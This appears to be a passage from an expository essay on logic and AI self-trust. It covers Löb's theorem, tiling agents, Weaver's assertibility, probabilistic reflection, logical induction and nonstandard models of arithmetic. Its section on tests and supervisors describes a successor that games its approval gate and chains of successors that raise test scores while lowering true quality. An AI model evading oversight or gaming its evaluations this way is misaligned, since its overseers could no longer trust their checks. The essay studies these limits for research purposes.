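Pakhomov and colleagues also worked out how long the orders need to be. For a true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", an order of length ω + 1 is enough. With two more alternations of "there is" and "for every", ω² + 1 is enough. They regard the existence of any such limit as a negative result. Turing had thought of classifying theorems by "depth", with deeper theorems requiring later stages, but the stage number measures very little if the names can carry the information.

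### Recognising legitimate names

The robot's designers first had to decide whether to trust the label. With progressions of this kind, they can trust every system with a legitimate name, provided PA is sound, but they have to judge which names are legitimate. Turing welcomed this separation. He divided mathematical reasoning into intuition, which makes spontaneous judgements, and ingenuity, which arranges propositions so that those judgements become easy. Gödel had shown that no formal system eliminates intuition, so Turing wanted to use it only for recognizing names and make every other step mechanical.

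It would be hard to tell the robot precisely which names count as natural. Walsh explains that nobody has a precise definition of "natural" here, and that there is no convincing evidence that one is possible. Natural names do exist, though. Gerhard Gentzen derived the consistency of PA from induction along an order of length ε₀ that is simple enough for people to understand its construction. When logicians keep to natural names, the number of steps a system requires is also a good measure of its strength. Short orders aren't automatically safer, either. Georg Kreisel showed that for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, one can prove its consistency by induction along an order of length ω, if the description of the order is artificial enough.

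Designers could instead choose one scheme of names in advance, up to some large ordinal, and forbid all others. This would prevent the robot from accepting a doctored name, but Turing noted that everything provable in this way is provable in a single system. A program can list what that system proves, so the system misses some true P-sentence. Turing also showed that under almost any reasonable scheme, if the theorems depend only on the stage and not on its name, some truths of the kind he was studying are never provable. Feferman corrected much of Penrose's logic but agreed with him that no procedure laid down beforehand can carry out the process for every stage that has a name.

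A robot that extends itself without a fixed limit therefore has to make judgements its designers didn't cover in advance. Turing wanted a system of this kind to show clearly which steps depended on intuition, and to give correct results whenever those steps were correct. A robot could meet the first requirement by recording, with each ☆, the names it had relied on. If a name turned out to be illegitimate, the robot could withdraw only the ☆s that depended on it.

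### Does accepting a system commit one to its soundness?

Even the first step, from PA to PA₁, needs a justification, because PA doesn't prove the new axiom. The usual justification is that anyone who accepts PA is already committed to its consistency. This is an instance of the "implicit commitment thesis", the thesis that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical system is thereby committed to further statements that don't follow from them. Colclough (2024) traces the name to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Walter Dean.

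If the thesis is correct, a machine that adds "PA is consistent" is marking more statements by a standard its designers already held; otherwise, it has changed the standard. If the label has the procedural meaning "derivable in PA", the machine has changed the standard whether or not the thesis is correct.

The thesis is most attractive when acceptance means certainty. It would be strange to be certain of PA's axioms and rules and still leave open whether they lead to 0 = 1. Brauer (2022) uses mathematical certainty to defend the thesis for principles of the form "if F proves A, then A". He requires that "F proves" have its standard definition, which excludes doctored descriptions like those in Turing's proof.

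*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses a more formal argument, based on two principles. The first is that you keep the same commitments if you rewrite your axioms in a way that elementary reasoning shows to be equivalent. The second is that if φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all recognisably among your axioms, you are committed to "every number has φ". Either principle can be interpreted so that it adds nothing to the original system, but together they yield uniform reflection. In outline, for a single sentence A:

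1. For each number n, F proves "if n codes a proof of A in F, then A". If n does code such a proof, F proves A. If it doesn't, F can check that it doesn't.
2. So we can add all these sentences to the axioms of F without changing what it proves. By the first principle, the commitments stay the same.
3. The axioms now include one such sentence for every n. By the second principle, anyone who accepts F is committed to "for every n, if n codes a proof of A in F, then A". This is the same as "if F proves A, then A".

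The first principle doesn't make Turing's trick possible again, because showing that "PA, and also 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is false" is equivalent to PA would require showing that the conjecture follows from PA's consistency.

Dean objected that some people have good reasons to accept a particular system and nothing stronger. William Tait identified finitary reasoning, which avoids completed infinite totalities, with a weak system called primitive recursive arithmetic. Someone who accepts only finitary reasoning can accept each proof in this system, but the claim that all its proofs are sound concerns the totality of such proofs, which is not a finitary notion. Daniel Isaacson held that PA captures the truths we can see from our grasp of the whole numbers alone, and that its consistency statement depends on further ideas. If either position is coherent, accepting a system does not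 always commit one to its soundness. Someone who holds either position could reject the second principle above, because it turns infinitely many separate axioms into one general claim.

In *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, Nicolai and Piazza (2019) take a middle position. They argue that everyone who accepts a system is committed to a fixed "semantic core", which includes the claim that its axioms are true. Whether they are committed to anything more, such as reflection principles, depends on why they accept the system. The core can be this modest because true axioms don't immediately give you true theorems. To show that the theorems are true, you have to prove by induction on the length of proofs that every step preserves truth. But someone who accepts PA has accepted induction only for properties that arithmetic can express, and by Tarski's theorem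 these don't include arithmetical truth.

This position suits a machine well, since a program that derives theorems from PA contains no reason for choosing PA. If the designers chose it because they understood the whole numbers and saw that the axioms were true of them, their reason also supports PA's consistency. If they chose it because years of use had produced no contradiction, they have some evidence that PA is consistent but little reason to think that everything PA proves is true, since N could also be used for years without producing a contradiction.

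N also raises a difficulty for the thesis. If accepting N committed someone to N's consistency, it would commit them to a contradiction, and so to every sentence. A defender can answer that nobody should have accepted N. But if the thesis is true, then before accepting a system one would have to check that it is consistent, that it stays consistent when the commitments that come with accepting it are added, that the larger system stays consistent when its own commitments are added, and so on.

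Cezary Cieśliński proposed deriving the commitments from what is believable for someone who accepts the system. Głowacki and Łełyk (2024), in *Reflecting on believability*, compare his theory with its rivals and argue that it does not support the view that truth is "epistemically light", though the use of truth in such arguments might suggest that it is. Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, examines a selection of arguments for the thesis and finds them all inadequate. Supporters have taken the thesis to imply that no consistency proof can give us a reason to believe a system consistent. Heck suggests treating soundness proofs as explanations of why reflection principles are true, not as attempts to justify them.

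A robot could also have a reason, independent of any implicit commitment, to add a consistency axiom. Feferman describes how proof theorists reduce the consistency of one system to that of another, and counts this as progress when there are stronger reasons to accept the second. Some systems assert that objects exist without constructing them, and proof theorists have justified various systems of this kind by reducing them to systems that construct everything they mention. A robot that trusted the constructive system could then accept that the other system is consistent without first accepting all its axioms as true.

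## Passing the label to a successor

A robot that extends its own system can simply adopt a new axiom. Designers might be stricter with a robot that builds another robot, and let it act only when it has proved from its existing axioms that the action is safe. Suppose the successor will use the same axioms and attach ☆ in the same way. If those axioms are sound, the label keeps its intended meaning after the handover, but the first robot can't prove this.

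Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the "Löbian obstacle" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if its decision rule approves building very similar agents, which in turn approve building similar agents, like a repeating pattern on a floor.

### The Löbian obstacle

The first robot can't check the successor's future actions one by one, since the successor is built to think of things the first robot hasn't. It has to show from the successor's rule that whatever the successor does will be safe. Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reasoning about such an agent Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on how hard it is to write characters cleverer than their author. Their paper *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists it among the open problems in designing highly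 reliable agents.

Let both robots reason in a formal system F that contains PA, and let both act only on proofs of safety.

1. Suppose the successor takes some action b. By its rule, F proves "b is safe".
2. The first robot needs to conclude that b is safe.
3. It therefore needs the principle "if F proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every action b.
4. By Löb's theorem, a consistent F proves this for a particular b only if F already proves that b is safe. The principle covers every b, so F would have to prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

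The obstacle appears even if the second machine never acts. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in F, so it can infer that F proves A, but it can't infer A. It has to get the proof and check every line, although it already knows the proof will pass. The machine can face the same obstacle with its own work if it has a short proof that an enormously long proof of A exists.

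Mathematicians who have Lean's kernel check AI-written proofs already work like Weaver's machine. This works well for individual statements with proofs of manageable length, but it doesn't let anyone approve a successor's marks in advance.

### A tower of ten systems

The simplest repair gives each robot a slightly weaker system than its builder's. Let F₀ be PA, and let each later system, up to F₉, add to the previous one the principle that whatever the previous one proves is true. Robot 1 reasons in F₉. It can prove that F₈ is sound, so it approves Robot 2, which reasons in F₈. Robot 2 approves Robot 3, which reasons in F₇, and so on. After nine handovers, Robot 10 reasons in PA and can't approve a successor that also reasons in PA.

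At each handover, the successor loses the ability to label some truths that its predecessor could label. Of the nine statements that F₀, F₁ and so on up to F₈ are consistent, Robot 1 can put a ☆ on all nine, Robot 2 on eight, Robot 6 on four, and Robot 10 on none. Every ☆ in the sequence is on a truth, so the label keeps its intended meaning, but the standard for applying it drops each time.

Trust is also one-way, from earlier robots to later ones. If Robot 6 finds an old printout on which Robot 1 marked "F₅ is consistent", it can prove neither the statement nor that Robot 1's marks are reliable. It could accept the old marks as new axioms, but it would then be using a stronger system than its builder approved.

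A tower of a million systems allows 999,999 handovers. Extending the tower past the finite levels still allows only finitely many, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends, however high it starts. For example, a robot at level ω can prove that every finite level is sound, so it can give its successor level one billion or any other finite level, but the level it chooses limits the number of handovers that can follow.

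### Countdowns with no stated length

The 2013 tiling paper has two constructions for an endless chain of agents. As Weaver describes them, each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start.

The first construction ties the length of the countdown to a search that, as far as anyone knows, never succeeds. Here is a version for P-sentences that uses the standard set theory ZFC and the sequence PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, in which each system adds the consistency of the one before. If ZFC is inconsistent, let k be the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction in it. The system Wₙ is PA with one extra axiom: "if there is such a k, and it is at least n, then PA₍ₖ₋ₙ₎ is consistent". A robot that reasons in Wₙ can prove that the next system, Wₙ₊₁, is consistent:

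1. Suppose ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves every axiom of Wₙ₊₁, so Wₙ₊₁ is consistent too.
2. Suppose instead that k exists. The robot can check the codes up to n, so it knows that k is larger than n. Its extra axiom then implies that PA₍ₖ₋ₙ₎ is consistent.
3. In that case the extra axiom of Wₙ₊₁ claims only that the system one step lower is consistent, which PA₍ₖ₋ₙ₎ proves. So Wₙ₊₁ is consistent in this case as well.

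For these systems, consistency is the same as soundness for P-sentences, so each robot can trust the next one's ☆s on them. The systems still weaken at every handover, though never below PA. Oddly, half of the robot's reason for trusting its successor concerns what would follow if set theory were inconsistent. The first robot, reasoning in W₀, can't prove that every system in the chain is consistent, because W₀ is one of them.

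The second construction, proposed by Fallenstein, avoids the weakening. It adds to PA a new symbol κ for some unspecified whole number. For each sentence φ(κ), it has the axiom "if κ is above 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)". If PA is sound, these axioms are true whatever number κ is. They hold trivially for κ = 0, because κ is not above 0. If everything the system proves is true for κ = 5, then φ(5) is true whenever the system proves φ(κ), so the axioms are true for κ = 6. The same step works from any number to the next.

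Suppose each robot acts only if it can prove that the action keeps things safe for κ handovers. If a successor has proved this about an action, and κ is above 0, its builder can conclude that the action keeps things safe for κ − 1 handovers. Adding the builder's own handover brings the total to κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. So the builder can approve a successor that uses exactly the same system and rule. People outside the system know that its theorems hold for every value of κ, so they can see that the chain is safe for any number of handovers.

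In a forum discussion, *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one participant assumed that a later agent would discover that κ was too small and be unable to continue. Another replied that such an agent never learns anything about κ and can always build its successor. The theorems must hold for both κ = 0 and κ = 1,000,000, so the system can't prove "κ is above 0" or "κ is below 1,000,000".

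Because the builder doesn't know the value of κ, it can conclude only "if κ is above 0, then S" when its successor puts a ☆ on S, and it can never prove that κ is above 0. It also can't prove that the chain of successors is safe for ever. The method suits only goals that divide into steps, such as "no robot marks a falsehood". It doesn't suit "some robot eventually proves this theorem", since each robot could leave the work to the next.

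Soares and Fallenstein later showed that certain proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove some basic favourable properties, according to *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014). The paper then shows that causal graphs of a particular structure, which represent how some events depend on others, are one such environment. A robot in a laboratory or a city would first have to prove that its surroundings have those properties, and proofs about the physical world are hard to produce.

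### Acting on what is assertible

One could try to get around Löb's theorem by changing the rule for action but not the logic. If A entitles a robot to do something, then "F proves A" would entitle it to do the same. This rule handles Weaver's assistant and the proof that is too long to write out, but Weaver found cases it doesn't cover. For example, the robot might prove "either A, or F proves A" without being able to prove either half separately, even though each half would justify the action.

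Another case involves general statements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a system could be designed so that whenever it proves "for every n, I can prove A(n)", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". Weaver showed that no consistent formal system containing PA has this property:

1. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in F", and reason in F.
2. If n does not code such a proof, F can verify this by checking, so F proves A(n).
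3. If n does code such a proof, F is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).
4. So F proves "for every n, F proves A(n)". With the desired property, F would go on to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids.

His alternative replaces "provable in F" with "assertible", which means the sentence has a perfect rational justification. He takes "if A, then A is assertible" as an axiom, but not the converse, "if A is assertible, then A", because the converse would imply that every proof is sound, including proofs that use it. The logic is intuitionistic, so it doesn't assume "A or not-A" for sentences about assertibility.

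Weaver added these principles to a system F, along with an axiom that F's axioms and the main principles themselves are assertible. The enlarged system proves that everything it proves is assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because the system can't drop the words "is assertible" and prove the consistency statement itself. Weaver then lets a robot act on "A is assertible" wherever it could act on A, and this covers all the cases above.

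Weaver also proved that if F is sound, the enlarged system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough. Suppose F is N, the consistent system that adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The enlarged version of N is still consistent, but it proves that "0 = 1" is assertible, and a robot that followed Weaver's rule would then be free to do anything. The robot won't detect that F is unsound, so its designers have to know that F is sound before they install the rule.

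These methods let a robot use an assistant that only proves theorems. Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder, because the robot must endorse all the successor's decisions at once. Weaver used repeated assertibility for this, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal will be achieved". Robot 1 requires κ₁ layers of assertibility, Robot 2 requires κ₂, and so on, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on without end. Ordinary whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever, but the equations are still consistent, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and large enough ordinary numbers satisfy any finite set. Weaver thought a "nonstandard flavor" was probably unavoidable without changing the problem.

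Weaver (2025) returned to assertibility in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, which presents a small system without arithmetic. The system includes the step from assertible to true as a rule, so once it has proved that A is assertible, it may conclude A. Weaver proved the system consistent, but adding the statement that "0 = 1" is not assertible would produce a contradiction. In intuitionistic logic this doesn't mean that "0 = 1" is assertible, only that the system can't rule it out. Designers of a label for certain truth would surely like the machine to accept that "0 = 1" never gets the label.

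### Probabilities that refer to themselves

A robot that assigns probabilities might avoid the obstacle by being almost sure of its own reliability. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues explored this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They add a symbol P to the language, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it gives 1 to the axioms and to every logical truth, and if the probability of φ is always the sum of the probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not-ψ". They also require the assignment to be almost completely informed about itself. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

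If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The diagonal lemma still supplies a liar-like sentence, G, equivalent to "the probability of G is below one half".

1. Suppose P(G) is below 1/2. By the condition, P is certain that it is below 1/2, which is equivalent to G. So P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(G) is above 1/2. Then P is certain that it is above 1/2, and so certain that G is false. So P(G) = 0, another contradiction.
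3. Therefore P(G) is exactly 1/2. The condition now makes P certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and within any narrower range around 1/2. It leaves P undecided, at even odds, about which side of 1/2 the value is on.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the work began, announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) and called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The loophole exists because the inequalities are strict. If P also had to assign probability 1 to statements of its exact values, it would assign probability 1 to P(G) = 1/2 and therefore to G being false, so the contradiction would return.

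The case of G alone shows why such an assignment exists. For each value p that P(G) might have, a well-informed assignment would give G probability 1 if p is below 1/2 and 0 if p is above 1/2, and could give it any probability from 0 to 1 if p is exactly 1/2. The graph of these probabilities against p runs along the top, drops vertically at 1/2 and continues along the bottom, so it must cross the diagonal, where the probability equals p, at 1/2. The full proof treats all sentences together. It matches each coherent assignment with the assignments that would be well informed about it, and a fixed-point theorem, which extends the crossing argument to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that some assignment is matched with itself.

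The theorem gives no way to find that assignment, and no program can compute it. If a program could calculate the probabilities to any desired precision, another program could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and keep either the sentence or its negation each time, choosing one that was reasonably probable given the earlier choices. The resulting list would be consistent, contain PA and settle every arithmetical question, and Gödel and Rosser showed that no program can produce such a list.

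Even an ideal reasoner with such probabilities couldn't use "probability 1" to mean "certainly true" for all sentences. Let H be equivalent to "the probability of H is below 1". If P(H) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to H, which is a contradiction. So P(H) is 1, and H is a false sentence labeled as certainly true. The assignment is wrong about H by less than any positive fraction, but "certainly true" doesn't allow for even that small an error.

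### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives a version that a computer can run. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) summarises it with an analogy to a stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits by trading against it while risking only a limited amount.

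The market deals with liar-like sentences by keeping traders uncertain. One such sentence is "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price were regularly 45 cents, traders would buy, because each share would turn out to be worth $1. If it were regularly 55 cents, they would sell. So as the days go on, the price for that day's version of the sentence approaches 50 cents so closely that fast traders can't exploit the difference.

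A similar argument shows that the reasoner trusts its later self. Suppose that today it assigns a 40% chance to its future probability for S exceeding 95%. It should then assign a probability of at least about 38% (0.95 × 0.40) to "S is true, and my future probability for S will exceed 95%". If its prices regularly fell short of this, a trader could buy shares in S early and sell them for more when the later price exceeded 95 cents. The theorem gives only partial weight to probabilities slightly above the threshold, because a sharp cut-off would bring back the liar-like sentences.

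If ☆ means "probability above 99%", the robot can treat its later ☆s as strong evidence without rechecking the arguments, but ☆ no longer marks certain truth. If the underlying axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its probability never approaches 1 or 0, however long the robot thinks. For a robot that uses the axioms of PA, one such sentence is the statement that PA is consistent.

The guarantees also apply only in the long run, with no date by which they must take effect. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so its first million days of prices could be replaced with nonsense and every theorem about it would still hold. Designers who have to approve a successor this year would need a bound on how wrong the prices can be now, and the criterion doesn't supply one.

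Approving a successor involves trusting its decisions as well as its beliefs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoners, though he gave no positive result. They sketch some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. Such an agent approves a successor because it expects good results from doing so. That may be a sensible reason to hand over control, but the first agent judges this by its own standards, and its mistakes would carry over into the judgement.

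### What the successor's ☆ tells its builder

Whether the successor's "certainly true" means the same as the builder's depends on whether one asks about the procedural meaning or the intended one. Two copies of F share the same procedural meaning, and if F is sound, they also share the intended meaning. The builder still can't rely on either copy's marks without checking them. The repairs give the builder something it can use, but most do so by changing the standard.

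| Method | What the builder can conclude when the successor marks S | Is the successor's standard the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Same system F | F proves S | yes |
| Tower of ten systems | S | no, weaker each time, for at most nine handovers |
| The systems Wₙ | S, if S is a P-sentence | no, weaker each time, but never below PA |
| Fallenstein's κ | if κ is above 0, then S | yes |
| Weaver's assertibility | S is assertible, so the builder may act on it | yes for an assistant; an acting successor follows a different rule for action |
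| Logical induction, with ☆ for "above 99%" | S is probably true, to about the same degree, in the long run | yes, for the same program on a later day |

Of these, Fallenstein's κ comes closest to passing on the same label in a form the builder can use. The condition that κ is above 0 is harmless from the outside, but the builder has to keep it as an assumption in every argument that relies on a successor's claims.

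### Tests and supervisors

Developers of current AI systems rarely have proofs that a new version is reliable, and instead run tests or have another system review it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) model this as a gate, a program that must always stop and either accept or reject a proposed successor. They prove that no gate can accept every successor that is a real improvement and reject all the rest. The proof uses the same trick as the program that gets a robot's prediction of whether it will halt and then does the opposite. A successor runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. The result also holds for a gate that flips coins and may be wrong up to a third of the time, because a program could work through all the possible flips.

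As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, the result about accepting or rejecting a successor is close to a classical theorem in computability. Designers can still reasonably use a gate that accepts a successor only if a sound system proves it is an improvement. Such a gate never accepts a bad successor, but it rejects some good ones, much as a sound label leaves some truths unmarked.

Handing the review to a stronger system transfers the difficulty to that system. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a tower in which each system supervises the one below and can also modify itself. No general procedure can determine whether a supervisor's verdicts will still hold after its next modification, and the same limit applies to any supervisor added above it. This limit concerns methods that must work for every program. Designers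 may still be able to prove that the verdicts will hold for a particular supervisor built to be easy to analyse.

Another response is to require less than a proof that the successor is sound. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust over a limited period. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can work perfectly if it only has to compare a finite list of candidates on tests of limited length, but the guarantee then covers only the test score. They also construct a chain of successors in which every handover raises the test score and lowers the true score.

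This could easily happen to ☆. Suppose a robot wrongly marks 100 of the 1,000 sentences in a fixed test. Each successor corrects one of those errors but puts a ☆ on two new falsehoods outside the test. Every handover passes the gate. After 100 handovers, the latest robot gets a perfect score but has 100 more false ☆s than the first.

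## Whether the marked statements are determinately true or false

Anyone who counts a robot's false ☆s assumes that every sentence it marks is either true or false. If a sentence is true on one legitimate reading and false on another, a ☆ on it is neither right nor wrong, and improving the robot's reasoning would not change that.

Penrose thought it was safe to assume that P-sentences are determinately true or false. He wrote that their truth or falsity is "an absolute matter" even on the weakest form of Platonism, the view that mathematical statements describe something independent of mathematicians. That form requires only that mathematical ideas be real in the sense that people can convey them to one another and that they belong to nobody in particular. A program either halts at some step or runs forever, whatever anyone believes about it. Penrose noted that strict intuitionists, who identify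 mathematical truth with proof, have trouble with P-sentences nobody has proved.

He was less confident about very large infinite sets. He wrote that their definitions may be nebulous and that their existence may be a matter of convention. His arguments didn't depend on whether such sets exist, but he conceded that their existence might occasionally bear on the truth of a P-sentence.

### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

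A model of a set of axioms is a structure in which they are all true. PA has models that contain the ordinary numbers and also extra "numbers" larger than all of them. Gaifman (2004), in *Non-standard models in a broader perspective*, traces these nonstandard models to papers that Thoralf Skolem published between 1922 and 1934. A short argument shows that they exist:

1. Add to PA a new name, c, and the axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2" and so on.
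2. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms. If the largest number in them were 1,000, the ordinary numbers would satisfy them all with c = 1,001. So no contradiction follows.
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of first-order axioms has a model. (First-order axioms of arithmetic can generalise about numbers, but not about all sets of numbers.) In this model, c is greater than every ordinary number.

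The model also contains c + 1, c − 1 and 2c. In this model, no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the ordinary numbers. Such a formula would be true of 0 and of the successor of any number it was true of, so by induction it would also be true of c.

Some nonstandard models satisfy exactly the same arithmetical sentences as the ordinary numbers, so they make no difference to a truth-label. Models that satisfy different sentences do make a difference. An example is a model of N, the consistent system that adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. In this model, an extra number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. A program that searches for a contradiction in PA never halts, but the sentence "the program halts" is true in this model, because the model contains a "record" of the run whose length is an extra number.

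A false P-sentence is false in every model of PA, because PA can verify any run that halts, but a true one is true in every model only if PA proves it. If the axioms of PA alone give the word "number" its meaning, then "PA is consistent" is not determinately true, and the determinately true P-sentences are just those that PA proves. The intended meaning of ☆ could then require nothing beyond derivability in PA.

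### Putnam's argument

The obvious answer is that we mean the ordinary numbers, whatever else the axioms allow. In *Models and Reality* (1980), the philosopher Putnam asked what could make it true that we mean those numbers.

Putnam worked mainly with set theory. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, if first-order axioms have a model, they have one with no more members than there are whole numbers, even if the axioms imply that some sets are larger. Everyone agrees that such a small model of set theory is not the intended one and that the axioms don't exclude it. Putnam argued that unintended models remain even given every theory that people would accept in the ideal limit of inquiry and every measurement they could make.

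Putnam's main example was the axiom V = L, which states that every set can be built by a definite procedure. Gödel came to believe it was false. Putnam proved that for any list of real numbers, even an infinite one, the standard set theory ZF has a model that contains them all and makes V = L true. The list could record the value of every measurable quantity in the universe. If only accepted theory and measurement determine which model we mean, and neither settles V = L, then nothing makes Gödel's belief correct.

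The models in that proof contain only the ordinary whole numbers, so every P-sentence has the same truth value in all of them. Putnam's general argument extends to any word whose meaning is supposed to come from theory and observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* sets it out. A consistent ideal theory has a model, and if the theory implies that the world is infinite, it has one the same size as the world. We can then pair the members of that model with the things in the world and reinterpret the theory's words to match, which makes the theory true.

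If every such reinterpretation were legitimate, any consistent set of ☆s would have its intended meaning. For example, a robot that put a ☆ on "PA is inconsistent" would mark a truth about a structure with extra numbers.

Putnam applied the argument to computers too. Some psychologists thought of the brain as a computer that works in an internal language, "mentalese". Putnam argued that if the brain's understanding of this language consists only of a program for using it, nothing gives the words a definite reference, because the program deals only with what is inside the computer.

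Adding an explanation doesn't help. Designers might tell the robot that a number is anything it could name with a numeral: 0, then "the successor of 0", and so on. But Halbach and Horsten point out in *Computational Structuralism* (2005) that PA already proves that every number has a numeral. A nonstandard model also satisfies this, because it has extra numerals for its extra numbers. Putnam made the same objection to the theory that a word refers to whatever causes its use. He called this "just adding more theory", since the word "causes" needs an interpretation too.

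He did not conclude that our words mean nothing definite. He thought the mistake was to describe the whole use of a language and then look for a separate interpretation: "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." In his view, people understand a language by mastering methods of verification, which can develop over time. The intended meaning of ☆ would then be close to a communal version of the confidence meaning.

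### Second-order axioms

Many philosophers have instead tried to find something that excludes the extra numbers. In the nineteenth century, Richard Dedekind did this by strengthening induction. PA's induction covers only properties that arithmetic can express, but a second-order axiom covers every set of numbers. Under this axiom, any set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members contains every number. The ordinary numbers form such a set, so there can't be any others.

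Feferman agreed that this works if "every set" really means every set, but no formal system can prove everything that follows from the axiom on that reading. Putnam pointed out that the words can also be read as covering only some of the sets, which might not include the set of ordinary numbers. Someone unsure which numbers we mean is unlikely to be surer which sets of numbers we mean. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) remarks that this defence of a unique structure for arithmetic relies on a much more complex structure also being unique.

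### Numbers as things we can calculate with

Halbach and Horsten suggest a different requirement: we must be able to calculate with numbers. If nobody could work out the sum of two objects even in principle, they argue, the objects aren't numbers. This requirement excludes the nonstandard models because of a theorem that Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959. As Hermes and Kirst (2023) state it in *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, the only countable model of PA whose arithmetical operations are computable is the standard one.

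A model is countable if we can give each member an ordinary whole number as a tag. For a nonstandard model, the theorem implies that no program can take the tags of any two members and return the tag of their sum. The standard proof runs roughly like this:

1. Let d be an extra number. PA proves that there is a number c with this property: for each i below d, the ith prime divides c exactly when program i halts with output 0 within d steps.
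2. Now take an ordinary number i. If program i really halts with output 0, the ith prime divides c. If it really halts with output 1, the ith prime doesn't divide c.
3. Suppose a program could add members of the model by their tags. Then it could also divide c by the ith prime, by searching for the quotient and remainder and checking them by repeated addition. So there would be a program S that always answers "yes" or "no", with "yes" for every program that outputs 0 and "no" for every program that outputs 1.
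4. But we can write a program that asks S about itself, then outputs 1 if S answers "yes" and 0 if S answers "no". S is wrong about this program, so addition in the model isn't computable.

The requirement has to specify the right operations. In *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, Pakhomov (2022) constructed a theory that has a computable nonstandard model even though it is equivalent to PA, in the sense that each can define the other's vocabulary. The theory's basic vocabulary is a single relation among three objects instead of addition and multiplication. He also proved that no theory equivalent in this way to all of true arithmetic has such a model.

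Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, accept that the intended model is the standard one but think the argument can't persuade a doubter. A function is computable if a machine always reaches the answer after finitely many steps, and "finitely many" is what the doubter finds unclear. They compare the argument with a much simpler one, which excludes extra numbers by requiring each number to have only finitely many numbers below it. Nobody would expect the simpler argument to convince the doubter, and they argue that the appeal to Tennenbaum's theorem is no better.

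Halbach and Horsten tried to avoid the circle by starting from practical computability, the ability to follow a procedure with symbols on paper, which people can learn without any theory of numbers. Button and Smith reply that people and machines only ever calculate with fairly small numbers, so to cover the rest we have to talk about what they could do in principle, which means in any finite number of steps. The philosopher Walter Dean, who had defended a version of the argument, later suggested in *Models and Computability* that part of our vocabulary for computation is relative to a model.

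This doubt differs from Kripke's about "plus" and "quus", since every model of PA gives the usual answer to 68 + 57. It concerns only statements about all numbers, which are the kind marked with a ☆.

### The physical world

The philosopher Hartry Field looked for something outside mathematics that could give "finite" a determinate meaning. He assumed, roughly, that time goes on forever and that any two moments are finitely many seconds apart. A collection is then finite if we can match its members with the seconds between two moments. Words such as "second" get their meaning partly from our contact with the world, so they might fix the meaning of "finite".

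In *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, the logician Torkel Franzén objected that Field's argument would not convince someone who thinks "finitely many" is indeterminate, because the assumption about time uses those words. Field (1998) agreed in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*. He was writing for people who already believe, as almost everyone does, that "finite" is determinate, but who are puzzled about how it could be.

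Field's answer makes the status of mathematics depend on physics. He added in a later message that if "finite" is indeterminate, a statement about all numbers might hold for every genuine number and still not be determinately true. So if his assumption about time were false, a ☆ on "PA is consistent" might not be determinately right.

### Two robots that compare numbers

Internal categoricity is a more recent approach, which avoids talking about models from the outside. Suppose robots A and B each have their own words for "number", "zero" and "successor". Each accepts the axioms of PA, and each accepts induction even for properties described in the other's words. In outline, they can then prove that their numbers match:

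1. Pair A's zero with B's zero. Whenever two numbers are paired, pair their successors.
2. By A's induction, every number of A's has a partner. By B's induction, every number of B's has one.
3. The pairing preserves addition and multiplication, so the robots' numbers have the same arithmetical properties.

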